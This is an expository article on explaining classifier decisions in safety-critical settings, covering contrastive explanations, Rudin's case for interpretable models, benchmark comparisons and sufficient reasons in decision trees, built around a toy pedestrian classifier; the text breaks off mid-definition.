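# Explaining Why a Classifier Put an Object in a Category, and What Safety-Critical Uses Demand

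## What it means to explain a classification

A classifier is a computer program that assigns things to categories. A bank may use one to sort loan applicants into good and bad risks, and a self-driving car needs one to distinguish pedestrians, bicycles, vehicles and other objects. Many classifiers now learn their rules from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote, and the learned rules are often too large for anyone to follow by reading. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to find out why such a program assigned a particular category and to explain the reason in a form people can use. These explanations matter most where a wrong category can injure someone or deprive them of a job, a loan or their liberty.

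### The parts of a classifier

An instance is the particular thing to be classified. A classifier receives a description of the instance as a set of features, and anything the features leave out cannot affect the result. Each feature is one measured property, such as an applicant's income or an obstacle's speed. The classifier outputs a label, which is the name of one category from a fixed list.

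To train a classifier, developers collect examples whose correct categories they already know. A training program then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until most of its labels match the known ones. The developers keep some examples out of training and use them afterwards to estimate how often the classifier will mislabel new instances.

Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a decision threshold. If an obstacle scores 0.4 for "person" and the threshold is 0.5, the classifier labels it "other". With a threshold of 0.3, it would label the same obstacle a person, but it would also mislabel a few more lamp posts as people. Developers usually set the threshold according to which mistake they consider worse, so their choice can be part of the reason for a label.

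Classifiers differ in how they get from features to a label. A decision tree is a sequence of questions about features. Each answer determines the next question, and the last answer leads to a leaf that carries the label. A tree ensemble combines many trees. In a random forest the trees vote, while in boosted trees each one adds an amount to a common score. A person can still read any one of the trees, but no single tree determines the outcome. A neural network passes the feature values (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. Large networks have billions of weights, and a single weight seldom corresponds to anything people have a name for.

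### A small obstacle classifier

An invented classifier with three features is small enough to check by hand. A vehicle's sensors have picked up something in the road, and the classifier must label it "person" or "other". Each feature is either yes or no:

- C: the object is near a crosswalk
- U: the object has an upright, person-sized outline
- W: the object moves at walking pace

The classifier is a decision tree with five leaves. It tests U first. If U is yes, it tests C next. If U is no, it tests W, and if W is yes, it then tests C.

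| Answers along the way | Label |
|---|---|
| U yes, C yes | person |
| U yes, C no | other |
| U no, W yes, C yes | person |
| U no, W yes, C no | other |
| U no, W no | other |

The tree gives the label "person" exactly when C and (U or W) is true. Three of the eight possible combinations of answers satisfy this rule.

The instance is a woman pushing a bicycle across the road between two crossings. Her values are C = no, U = yes and W = yes, and the tree labels her "other".

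The toy example resembles one finding about a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the vehicle's system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The real system, which combined radar, lidar (a laser range-finder) and cameras, did not use this tree.

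### Explanation, justification and disclosure

Someone who demands an account of the woman's label may want to know what produced it (explanation), to know whether it was right (justification), or to see the program (disclosure). An organisation can grant one of these requests without granting the others. The table above discloses the toy classifier completely. The woman's label is wrong, since she is a person, so it has no justification, but like every wrong label it has an explanation.

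Miller's survey of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the system reached it. By this definition, a bank can justify refusing a loan by pointing to the applicant's unpaid debts, even if the classifier based the refusal on her postcode. Lawyers often use the terms differently. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) describes a legal usage in which an explanation names the main factors behind a decision, and a justification includes both that explanation and the reasons the decision was right and just, so nobody can fully justify a decision without explaining it.

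The builders of early expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules written down by specialists, encountered this difference decades ago. At first they gave users the rules in words. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that this proved inadequate and that developers turned to arguments for why a decision made sense, which researchers credited with better adoption. It also warns that justification can turn into persuasion. Miller describes the same temptation. If the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing but less likely account may serve the explainer better than the true cause. That would be dangerous in a safety-critical system, because a convincing argument could conceal a fault. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the classifier actually computed, guards against this.

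Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" more broadly, to mean whether the model should be used at all, given everyone it will classify. In their account, this has a moral side, which includes fairness and legitimacy, and an epistemic side, which is reliability. Developers can establish reliability from the track record, without looking inside the model. They measure errors on test data, and if the test set is large enough and resembles the cases met in use, the error rate should carry over. It is clearer to call Huang and Grote's broader sense "justification of the model" and to keep "justification" alone for the single label, because even a classifier that is right 99 times in 100 is wrong about some people, and its track record does not identify them.

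*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists disclosure as including the model, its objective, its features and weights, the code, the training data and their sources, and the validation results. A decision-maker with trade secrets or private records to protect can release less, such as a high-level description of the method or statistics on how representative the data are.

None of this material explains a decision by itself. Much of a learned classifier is general-purpose code for training and arithmetic, and the decision about a given applicant depends on weights that came from the data. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) therefore treats publishing source code as a significant step, but one that is rarely sufficient without transparency about the data, which conflicts with the privacy of the people in the dataset. Size is another obstacle.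 *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) discusses HART, a random forest that police in Durham, England, used to estimate the risk that an arrested person would reoffend. It had nearly 4.5 million decision points spread over hundreds of trees. No one could find the reason for a decision by reading them all, even though each is a plain question. As *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, investigators therefore have to run data through a program and observe the output. They need access to do this, which is the best argument for disclosure to auditors even where publication would tell the public little.

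### One decision and the whole model

XAI researchers call an explanation local if it concerns one output and global if it describes the model's overall behaviour. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) includes this distinction in its basic vocabulary. A complete global description of the obstacle tree takes one line, but any global description of a forest like HART that is short enough to read has to omit most of the model, and the omitted part may have decided the case being explained. For example, if a bank reports that income is the most important feature across all its applicants, an applicant who was refused because of a recent change of address does not learn why.

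An explanation of one decision also does not show how the classifier behaves in general. Knowing that this applicant was rejected because of their address does not show how many others will be, or whether address matters when income is high. To judge whether an error will happen again, an engineer needs a description of the other instances that would get the same label for the same reason, which is broader than an explanation of one decision but narrower than an account of the whole classifier. Only some explanations of single decisions include such a description, so it is worth checking for one before generalising from a single case.

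### Why this rather than that

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, but they leave the alternative unstated. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant attributes it to the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization attributes it to the government's failure to stock reserves of food. Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries. Lipton calls the alternative that did not happen the foil. Miller adopts this term and calls what did happen the fact.

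It is harder to say what a contrastive answer must contain. One proposal is to explain the fact and then point out that it ruled out the foil, but Lipton objects that the fact often does not rule out the foil. For example, Smith contracted paresis, a late consequence of syphilis, and Jones did not, but Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting paresis too. The philosopher David Lewis proposed citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. This condition is too weak. India's empty food stores meet it because they would not have caused a famine in Egypt, but they cannot explain why India starved and Egypt did not if Egypt's stores were also empty. Lipton proposes citing a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. On this account, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones never had syphilis. Lipton concedes that the account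 is unfinished, particularly for cases that differ in several relevant ways. Two obstacles on a road nearly always differ in this way.

He also suggests that Jones is only a stand-in for a healthy Smith. The ideal experiment would compare Smith with himself in the closest possible world where he stayed healthy, but nobody can observe that world. The experiment is easy with a classifier. Anyone who can run the program can change the instance's features, run it again, and search for the closest version that receives a different label. Many methods for explaining classifications are variations on that search.

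Miller uses an imaginary arthropod classifier to show how the answer depends on the foil. In its simple model, a beetle has six legs, two eyes and two wings; a spider has eight legs, eight eyes and no wings; and a fly has six legs, five eyes and two wings. If someone asks why the classifier labeled an image "beetle" rather than "spider", the answer is that the animal has six legs. If they ask why "beetle" rather than "fly", the answer is that it has two eyes rather than five, since both animals have six legs and two wings. Both answers are correct, and both are far shorter than a full list of what makes something a beetle.

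In the dialogue that Miller writes for this system, a person goes on asking about an image with the label "spider", and the answers come from further and further back:

- Why "spider" rather than "beetle"? The animal has eight legs.
- Why eight legs rather than six? The system counted them, and can highlight them on the image.
- How does it know that spiders have eight legs? Almost all the eight-legged animals in the training data carried that label.
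- Why not an octopus? The system's only function is to classify arthropods.

An explanation of a classification can concern the rule, the measurement, the data or the program's intended purpose. After an accident, any of these could be at fault, so an explanation that covers only the rule leaves out three possible sources of the fault.

Miller borrows a classification of foils from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish contrasts between two properties of one object, between two objects, and between two times. For the woman with the bicycle, these contrasts give three questions. Why did she get "other" rather than "person"? Why did she get "other" when a man further up the road got "person"? If her label had changed as she walked, why would it have changed at that moment? *Why this and not that?* (2025) states such problems in formal logic. In one version, the task is to find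 the difference between two similar cases with different properties. A global version compares everything that fits only the first of two descriptions with everything that fits only the second.

Some philosophers hold that every why-question is contrastive, meaning that it asks why one thing happened rather than another, even if the speaker doesn't name the alternative. Others disagree, and Shan's survey of the dispute, *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, finds that neither side has made its case. "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" could mean why green rather than yellow, why it burned rather than not, or why this sample rather than another, which favours the contrastive view. But a chemist may want the mechanism that makes the flame green, with no other colour in mind. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes another objection to the contrastive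 view, that older theories of explanation can handle contrasts well enough. It still recommends contrastive explanations for XAI because they address one event and are simpler to produce than an account of the whole model, reasons that hold whether or not every why-question is contrastive.

When a classifier has only two categories, naming the other category doesn't narrow the question. "Why 'other' rather than 'person'?" then means the same as "why 'other' rather than not 'other'?", and Lipton, as Miller reports, showed that a question of this form calls for all the causes of the fact. The asker therefore has to specify what she wants to know. She may want to know which feature values were enough to guarantee the label, which logicians working on XAI call a sufficient reason, or which changes could have altered it. These two questions can have quite different answers for the same instance.

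### Who asks, and what they need to know

The people who put questions to a classifier want different things from it. In the case of an obstacle classifier the main ones are these:

| Who asks | Typical question | What a useful answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What in the model or the data produced this label, and will it happen again? | Fine detail, faithful to the computation |
| Operator, who uses or supervises the system while it works | Is this label right, or should I step in? | Something readable in the time available |
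| Affected person | Why this label and not another, and was it right? | Plain words, and facts she can act on |
| Investigator | Why did the system produce this label at this moment, and not a correct one? | A record of the inputs and outputs at the time |
| Regulator | Is the system acceptable over the whole range of its use? | Documentation and test results for the whole model |

Other lists divide the groups differently. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* reports one with users, developers, affected parties, regulators and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use). These groups' needs conflict, and a printout of weights that suits a developer would be useless to a pedestrian. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) calls for explanations that prioritise technical faithfulness and granularity for developers, and accessible ones for people affected by the decisions,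 who may never use the system themselves.

The affected person's question can be divided further. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims for a different decision next time, from contestation, which aims to have the present decision revoked. An applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview can plan for next year, but she has learned little about whether the rejection was a mistake. For the woman on the road, the advice for next time would be to use the crossing, which assumes that it was acceptable for the classifier to miss her.

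Accident investigators and courts ask different questions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable causes of an accident and recommends changes, but by regulation it does not assign fault or blame. Its explanation of why a system mislabelled someone therefore does not settle who is responsible.

The audience for explanations changes over the life of a system. During development, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), it consists mostly of researchers, data scientists and subject-matter specialists who want to improve the model. After deployment it includes managers, customers and others, some of whom want evidence that the system meets legal and ethical standards. The same person may also want different explanations at different times. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues in which people adopted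 the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. For example, a safety driver may want to know whether to brake while on the road, and later want to know, as an engineer would, why the system keeps losing track of cyclists at dusk.

No text therefore counts as an explanation for everyone. Under the definition in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, whether something explains depends on what the recipient already knows, the situation and what the recipient is trying to do. *GFGE* (2026) applies this point to the field's two main strategies. Neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has decided, automatically meets the recipient's need. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) observes a drawback of answering each question only as it arises: the information gathered stays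 isolated, and somebody must compute it again when a similar question comes up. By then it may be too late for an investigator, if nobody kept the inputs.

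## Choosing a readable model or an opaque one

Developers who want explanations from a classifier can build a model that people are able to read, such as a small decision tree, or build an opaque one and rely on post-hoc explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for readable models. Her argument runs as follows:

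1. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model does not match what the model computes.
2. On tables of data with meaningful columns, a readable model often loses little or no accuracy.
3. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

### Can an explanation match the model?

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader cannot tell whether her own case is in the other 10%.

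This objection applies to surrogate trees, which imitate a whole model. To make one, a developer runs the opaque model on many objects, records its labels, and trains a small tree to reproduce those labels instead of the true ones. People then read the tree in place of the model. The usual measure of fidelity is the share of objects on which the tree and the model agree.

High overall fidelity can hide disagreements on the objects that matter most. Suppose that 10,000 objects include 200 pedestrians, and that the opaque model correctly labels each object "pedestrian" or "other". A surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the model on 500 objects, which could include every pedestrian. A surrogate that labels everything "other" has 98% fidelity but doesn't explain how the model identifies pedestrians. *DeforestVis* (2023) warns that overall agreement may be inadequate when one category is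 rare or one kind of error is more serious. Fidelity can also vary between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports gaps of up to 13.5% for surrogate models. Developers should therefore measure agreement separately for each category and for each group that an error could harm.

A larger surrogate is more faithful but harder to read. *LIMEtree* (2020) proves that a surrogate tree is guaranteed perfect fidelity if it can have one leaf for every combination of yes/no feature values. That means eight leaves for the obstacle classifier's three features, but more than a million for 20.

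Even a surrogate that reproduces a classifier's labels can misrepresent how the classifier arrives at them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model could predict the scores fairly well and still be wrong about how COMPAS produces them.

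Rudin's objection is weaker against explanations of a single decision, which can be exact and still much shorter than the model. In the obstacle tree, "not near a crosswalk" guarantees the label "other", whatever the other two features are. Rudin gives a similar example in which a lender's model might contain hundreds of rules for refusing a loan, but an applicant needs to see only one that applies to her. Such guarantees are harder to compute for an opaque model, but Rudin's argument doesn't rule them out.

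### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Rudin's evidence comes partly from projects she worked on. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, readable models did as well as opaque ones. She also compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs, with a list of three rules that a program learned from data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. This comparison shows that a secret model can be needlessly complicated, but it doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning, because specialists designed COMPAS by hand.

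Larger comparisons are now available. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a continuously updated benchmark of 51 datasets. It ranks methods by Elo rating, a system best known from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of comparisons. These are some of the ratings for its 38 classification datasets in late October 2026, as Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *TabAbax*:

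| Method | Type | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model for tables | 1929 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model for tables | 1845 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1416 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1400 |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | Readable | 1302 |
| Linear model | Readable | 1070 |
| Random forest, default settings | Tree ensemble | 1000 |

A foundation model for tables is a neural network pretrained on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and labels the remaining rows without further training. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a generalized additive model. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, which people can view as a curve, and can also include terms for pairs of features.

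By these ratings, the EBM would lose to LightGBM on about two datasets in three and to LimiX-2 on 97% of datasets. Its rating of 1302 is for a combination of several EBMs. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read, is rated 1268.

Elo scores depend on how often a method wins, not by how much, so a method that is always slightly better can have a huge lead. *TabTune* (2025) reports accuracy of 85–88% for the foundation models of late 2025 and 83–86% for boosted trees. Newer models have probably widened that gap. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many problems with noisy outcomes, and cannot do so. The 2026 rankings count against a claim that strong, but they are compatible with her earlier, more careful claim that the difference is often small.

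The benchmark also leaves out a step Rudin considers essential, in which people read a model and then improve its features. Erickson and colleagues test each method on fixed datasets, so their ranking can't confirm or refute the benefit of this step. In the New York project, engineers could read the models, spot mistakes in the data and suggest better features, and this improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm did.

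TabArena's test rows also resemble its training rows, but data in practice often differs from the training data. Cheng and colleagues report results on another benchmark, BeyondArena, which includes data from later periods and from groups absent from training. The leading foundation model there, Kumo-Tabular, would beat LightGBM on about 82% of classification datasets, compared with 95% on TabArena.

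Choosing among readable methods takes some trial and error. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven of them on 79 classification datasets. EBMs were slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly behind, but the rest had no stable order. The size and shape of a dataset did not predict which method would perform best.

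### Finding the best small tree

Decision trees have a reputation for mediocre accuracy, which Rudin blames partly on the way people usually build them. The standard algorithm, CART, dates from 1984 and is greedy: it picks the question that best separates the categories at that point, moves on, and never reconsiders the choice. An optimal method searches for the tree with the lowest total score:

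score = share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves

The penalty λ (lambda) is how much extra error the developer will accept to have one fewer leaf. Suppose λ is 0.005. A tree with 20 leaves and 8% error scores 0.08 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.18. A tree with 5 leaves and 9% error scores 0.09 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.115, which is better because it is lower. The larger tree's 15 extra leaves reduce the error by one percentage point, but they would need to reduce it by more than 7.5 points to outweigh their penalty.

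Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Programs make the search practical by skipping most of it. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) explains that once a first question has divided the data, the program can solve the two parts independently. It also stores each solution to reuse it, because different sequences of questions often lead to the same subset of examples.

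The program can discard many trees without examining them. Once it has found the tree that scores 0.115, it can ignore every tree with 23 or more leaves, since the penalty alone would be at least 0.115. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) proves several limits of this kind, including that every question in an optimal tree must apply to at least 2λ of the training data, which is 1% here. With such methods, programs can now find optimal trees for datasets with hundreds of thousands of examples.

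Van der Linden and colleagues compared optimal and greedy trees on 109 real datasets. The optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average. With plenty of data and no depth limit, greedy trees were at least as accurate but still larger. The main benefit of optimal trees is therefore that they are easier to read.

The formula needs care when one category is rare. Among the 10,000 objects with 200 pedestrians, a single-leaf tree that labels everything "other" has 2% error and scores 0.025. A five-leaf tree that made no mistakes would also score 0.025, so the search would not favor it. Billa and colleagues found that the optimal tree method they tested was sensitive to unbalanced categories. Developers can correct for this by giving some errors more weight. If each missed pedestrian counts as ten errors, the single-leaf tree scores 0.205 and the five-leaf tree still scores 0.025.

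### When many models are equally good

On many datasets, a large number of different models achieve almost the same accuracy. Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) traces the effect to noise in the data, randomness in training, and developers' choices, such as which features to include.

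Rudin uses multiplicity to explain why accurate readable models should exist. When outcomes are noisy, complicated models tend to fit the noise and do worse on new data, so developers turn to simpler ones, and many of those perform about equally well. A simple model can also often approximate a complicated one closely. If many different models are good, some of them are likely to be simple, so a readable model is likely but not guaranteed, and finding it may be hard. The argument also depends on noise, as when two people with identical records differ in whether they reoffend. Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker for problems without such noise, which include most image recognition, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

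Multiplicity also makes the explanation of a single case depend on which model the developers picked. Suppose a second obstacle tree labels an object "person" exactly when it has an upright outline and moves at walking pace, and makes as many errors on the test data as the original. The woman with the bicycle is "other" under the original tree and "person" under the second. Now suppose a man in a wheelchair, who has no upright outline, crosses at walking pace away from a crosswalk. Both trees label him "other", the original because he is not near a crosswalk and the second because of his outline.

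*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites work showing that, in practice, equally good models can disagree about particular cases, or make the same predictions while assigning conflicting importance to the features. A readable model does not solve this problem. Its explanation is faithful to the model, but the developers could have chosen an equally good model with a different explanation. The person affected may therefore have grounds to challenge the decision.

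Rudin considers this freedom an advantage because specialists can choose the version that makes most sense to them, but to do so they need to know what the alternatives are. Programs can now list every good small tree, so developers could count how many label the woman "other" and how many do so because of the crosswalk. If the good trees disagree about her, developers need a reason other than accuracy for choosing one.

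### Which to choose

For tables with meaningful columns and noisy outcomes, such as credit records or criminal histories, it makes sense to start with a readable model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and trees, then moving to additive models and then to more complex ones, measuring the gain at each stage. If a surrogate tree is about as accurate as the opaque model it imitates, the developers can use the tree itself.

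Neural networks are much more accurate than readable models on images, sound and raw sensor data, and single pixels are not meaningful features. Rudin describes one partial solution, networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, at about the accuracy of ordinary networks. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) does something similar for tables. Its model computes each prediction as a weighted average of the labels of training examples, so a user can see which examples counted. It performed on par with other foundation models on 55 datasets, but the layers that determine which examples are similar remain opaque. An obstacle classifier could also use a network to detect outlines and a readable tree to assign the label. A user could then read the rule behind the label,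 but could not see why the network made a mistake in detecting an outline.

High stakes make explanations more valuable, but they also make errors more harmful, so they don't by themselves determine which kind of model to choose. A model that is two percentage points more accurate avoids 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. Rudin answers that opaque models cause errors that benchmarks miss. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries for COMPAS, more than half of the completed forms will contain a mistake. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot allow for it. These are good reasons to prefer a readable model when the measured difference in accuracy is small. When the difference is large, they have to be weighed against the harm from the extra errors and the possibility that proven reliability could replace explanation.

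Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes uses. The stricter would forbid an opaque model wherever a readable one performs equally well. The milder would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The milder rule is easier to defend, since it makes developers try a readable model and lets others judge whether any gain in accuracy justifies the opaque one. A readable model can be useful even if it is less accurate. Anyone who reads the obstacle tree can see that it mislabels every person away from a crosswalk, but this fault would barely affect its score on a test set with few such people.

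## Explaining the decision of a single tree

A decision tree gives one explanation for each label it assigns. This is the path, the list of conditions the instance met on its way to a leaf. For the woman with the bicycle, the path is "upright outline, not near a crosswalk". Any object that meets both conditions gets the label "other", so the path is a correct explanation. But a path can include conditions that made no difference to the label, and a short procedure removes them.

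### From the path to a sufficient reason

1. Write down the conditions on the path.
2. Drop one of them, so that its feature can take any value. Features that the path never mentions are free as well.
3. Go through the tree again from the top. At a question about a free feature, follow every branch. At a question about a fixed feature, follow only the branch that matches the instance.
4. If this search reaches a leaf with a different label, put the condition back. If it doesn't, leave the condition out for good.
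5. Do the same for each remaining condition.

What remains is a sufficient reason: it guarantees the label, and nothing more can be dropped from it.

The woman's path has two conditions. If U is dropped and C stays fixed at "no", the search can reach three leaves, all labeled "other", so U is unnecessary. If C is dropped too, the search reaches the leaf "U yes, C yes", which is labeled "person", so C is necessary. The only sufficient reason for her classification is "not near a crosswalk".

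Each condition needs only one test. Freeing more features can only make more leaves reachable, so a condition that was necessary early in the procedure is still necessary at the end.

The reason reveals a design fault that the path hides. An engineer who reads "upright outline, not near a crosswalk" might suspect that the bicycle confused the outline detector and work on improving it. The reason shows that even a perfect detector would not have changed the decision. The reason also connects incidents that look unrelated. The man in a wheelchair from the earlier comparison of two trees has the path "no upright outline, walking pace, not near a crosswalk". His path ends at a different leaf from the woman's and shares only one condition with hers, so an engineer reading the two incident reports might look for two faults. Both paths reduce to the same reason, which points to a single fault.

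### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to instance x. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, use definitions equivalent to these:

- A set S of features is a **sufficient reason** for x if every instance z that matches x on S has the same label, f(z) = f(x), and no smaller set within S has this property.
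- A set Y of features is a **contrastive explanation** for x if some instance z that differs from x only on features in Y has another label, f(z) ≠ f(x), and no smaller set within Y has this property.

A sufficient reason shows why the tree gave an object its label, and a contrastive explanation shows why it didn't give the object a different one. For the woman, both are the set {C}. A cardboard box lying still in the road, away from any crosswalk, has "no" for all three features, and the tree labels it "other".

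| Sufficient reasons for the box | Contrastive explanations for the box |
|---|---|
| {C} | {C, U} |
| {U, W} | {C, W} |

The tree gives the box this label whenever the box is away from a crosswalk or has neither the outline nor the pace of a person. To be labeled a "person", the box would have to be near a crosswalk and also gain either the outline or the pace.

The two columns determine each other. Each sufficient reason is a minimal set of features that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. Logicians call this minimal hitting-set duality. If a sufficient reason shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, all the features in that explanation would be free to change, and changing them could alter the label. This would contradict the guarantee that keeping the features in a sufficient reason fixed preserves the label. Conversely, if a set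 of features shares at least one with every contrastive explanation, the features outside it do not contain a complete contrastive explanation, so changing them cannot alter the label.

A feature therefore belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. The woman's outline and pace belong to neither, so they did not affect her label.

In a tree, contrastive explanations are easy to find. Each leaf with a different label gives a list of the features on which the instance fails that leaf's conditions, and the contrastive explanations are the lists that contain no other list. The obstacle tree has two "person" leaves. The woman fails one leaf's conditions only on C and the other's on both U and C. The second list contains the first, so {C} is the only contrastive explanation.

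### How much of a path is redundant

Three of the obstacle tree's five paths contain at least one redundant condition. Testing C first would reduce the tree to four leaves and make the woman's path the same as her reason. But an object near a crosswalk that moves at a walking pace and has no upright outline would still have a path of three conditions, although C and W are enough to classify it as a "person". No order of the three questions removes all the redundancy.

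Izza and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much longer a path can be than the reason. For example, a tree might output "alarm" if any of a building's 20 smoke detectors has gone off. The tree has to check the detectors one at a time, so its longest path to "alarm" consists of 19 silent detectors followed by one that has gone off. The last condition is enough to guarantee the output. With m detectors, the longest path has m conditions and the reason has one. This holds for every tree that computes the rule correctly, including the smallest.

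Redundancy is also common in practice. Izza and colleagues list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and all of them have redundant paths, ranging from 11% to 80% of the paths in a tree. In four published examples of optimal trees, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. One of these trees, which classifies tic-tac-toe boards, has a path that tests five squares when two are enough to determine the class.

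They also trained trees on 67 public datasets with two learning programs. With one program, an average of 32.1% of the paths were redundant, and with the other, 46.9%. The share of unnecessary features on those paths averaged between 16% and 65%, depending on the dataset. Deep trees had more redundancy. In one tree trained on thyroid data, a path of 40 tests could be reduced to reasons of five or six features, partly because deep trees often test the same feature repeatedly.

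Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable, if interpretable means having short explanations. In their example, an unnecessary condition distracts a physician from the symptoms that matter. But their timings weaken this conclusion by showing that the redundancy is quick to remove. With the slower of the two learning programs, training took 70 seconds on average, while removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds per tree. The results are a good argument against showing someone the raw path, but a weaker argument against using trees, since few other classifiers allow such a quick and exact correction.

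### One label, many reasons

The procedure finds one reason, but there may be others. The box's path is "no upright outline, not at walking pace", and neither condition can be dropped, so the procedure returns {U, W}. It misses the reason {C} because the tree never tested C for the box. Starting from all the instance's features instead can find reasons outside the path, but the result depends on the order in which features are dropped. For the box, dropping C first leads to {U, W}, while dropping U first leads to {C}.

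Larger trees can have enormous numbers of reasons. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, prove that the number can grow exponentially with the number of features, even in shallow trees. They trained trees on 90 datasets and counted the explanations for up to 100 instances per tree. These are the medians for some of the datasets:

| Dataset | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
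|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 16 | 13 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 54 |
| Spam | 15,712 | 50 |
| Handwritten digits, 3 or 8 | 14,849,376 | 62 |
| Loans | 459,258,918,095,775 | 157 |

One image of a digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons, some of which shared few pixels. Audemard and colleagues set no limit on the depth of their trees, and the recidivism trees averaged nearly 14,000 nodes, so these figures are much higher than they would be for a tree small enough to read.

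Each contrastive explanation comes from a leaf with another label, so there are at most as many contrastive explanations as there are such leaves. A sufficient reason combines at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, so the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially. For example, ten contrastive explanations of two features each, with no feature in common, would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons. A program can therefore list every contrastive explanation quickly, but listing every sufficient reason may be infeasible.

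When there are too many reasons to list, a program can summarise them. Audemard and colleagues call a feature necessary if it is in every sufficient reason and relevant if it is in at least one, and they show how to find both kinds quickly. Another digit image had 19,115,685 sufficient reasons, but only six necessary pixels and 94 relevant ones. *Sufficient Reasons*, part of the manual for PyXAI, a software library that does these calculations, gives a smaller example from the COMPAS data. One person's classification has 15 sufficient reasons. A low value for a field called "score factor" is in all 15, not being under 25 is in 12, and having no prior offences is in eight. Someone who saw only one of the 15 could not tell which of its conditions were necessary.

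### Reasons that hold most of the time

Sufficient reasons can be long. In the experiments by Audemard and colleagues, the median reason had 15 conditions for the spam data and 22 pixels for telling a 4 from a 9. This is partly because the guarantee allows no exceptions, so one odd combination of features can require another condition. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) say in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this rigidity is commonly criticized, and researchers have responded with a relaxed version.

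The relaxed version fixes the features in S at the instance's values and draws the others at random. S is a δ-sufficient reason (δ is the Greek letter delta) if the label stays the same with probability at least δ:

Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S ] ≥ δ

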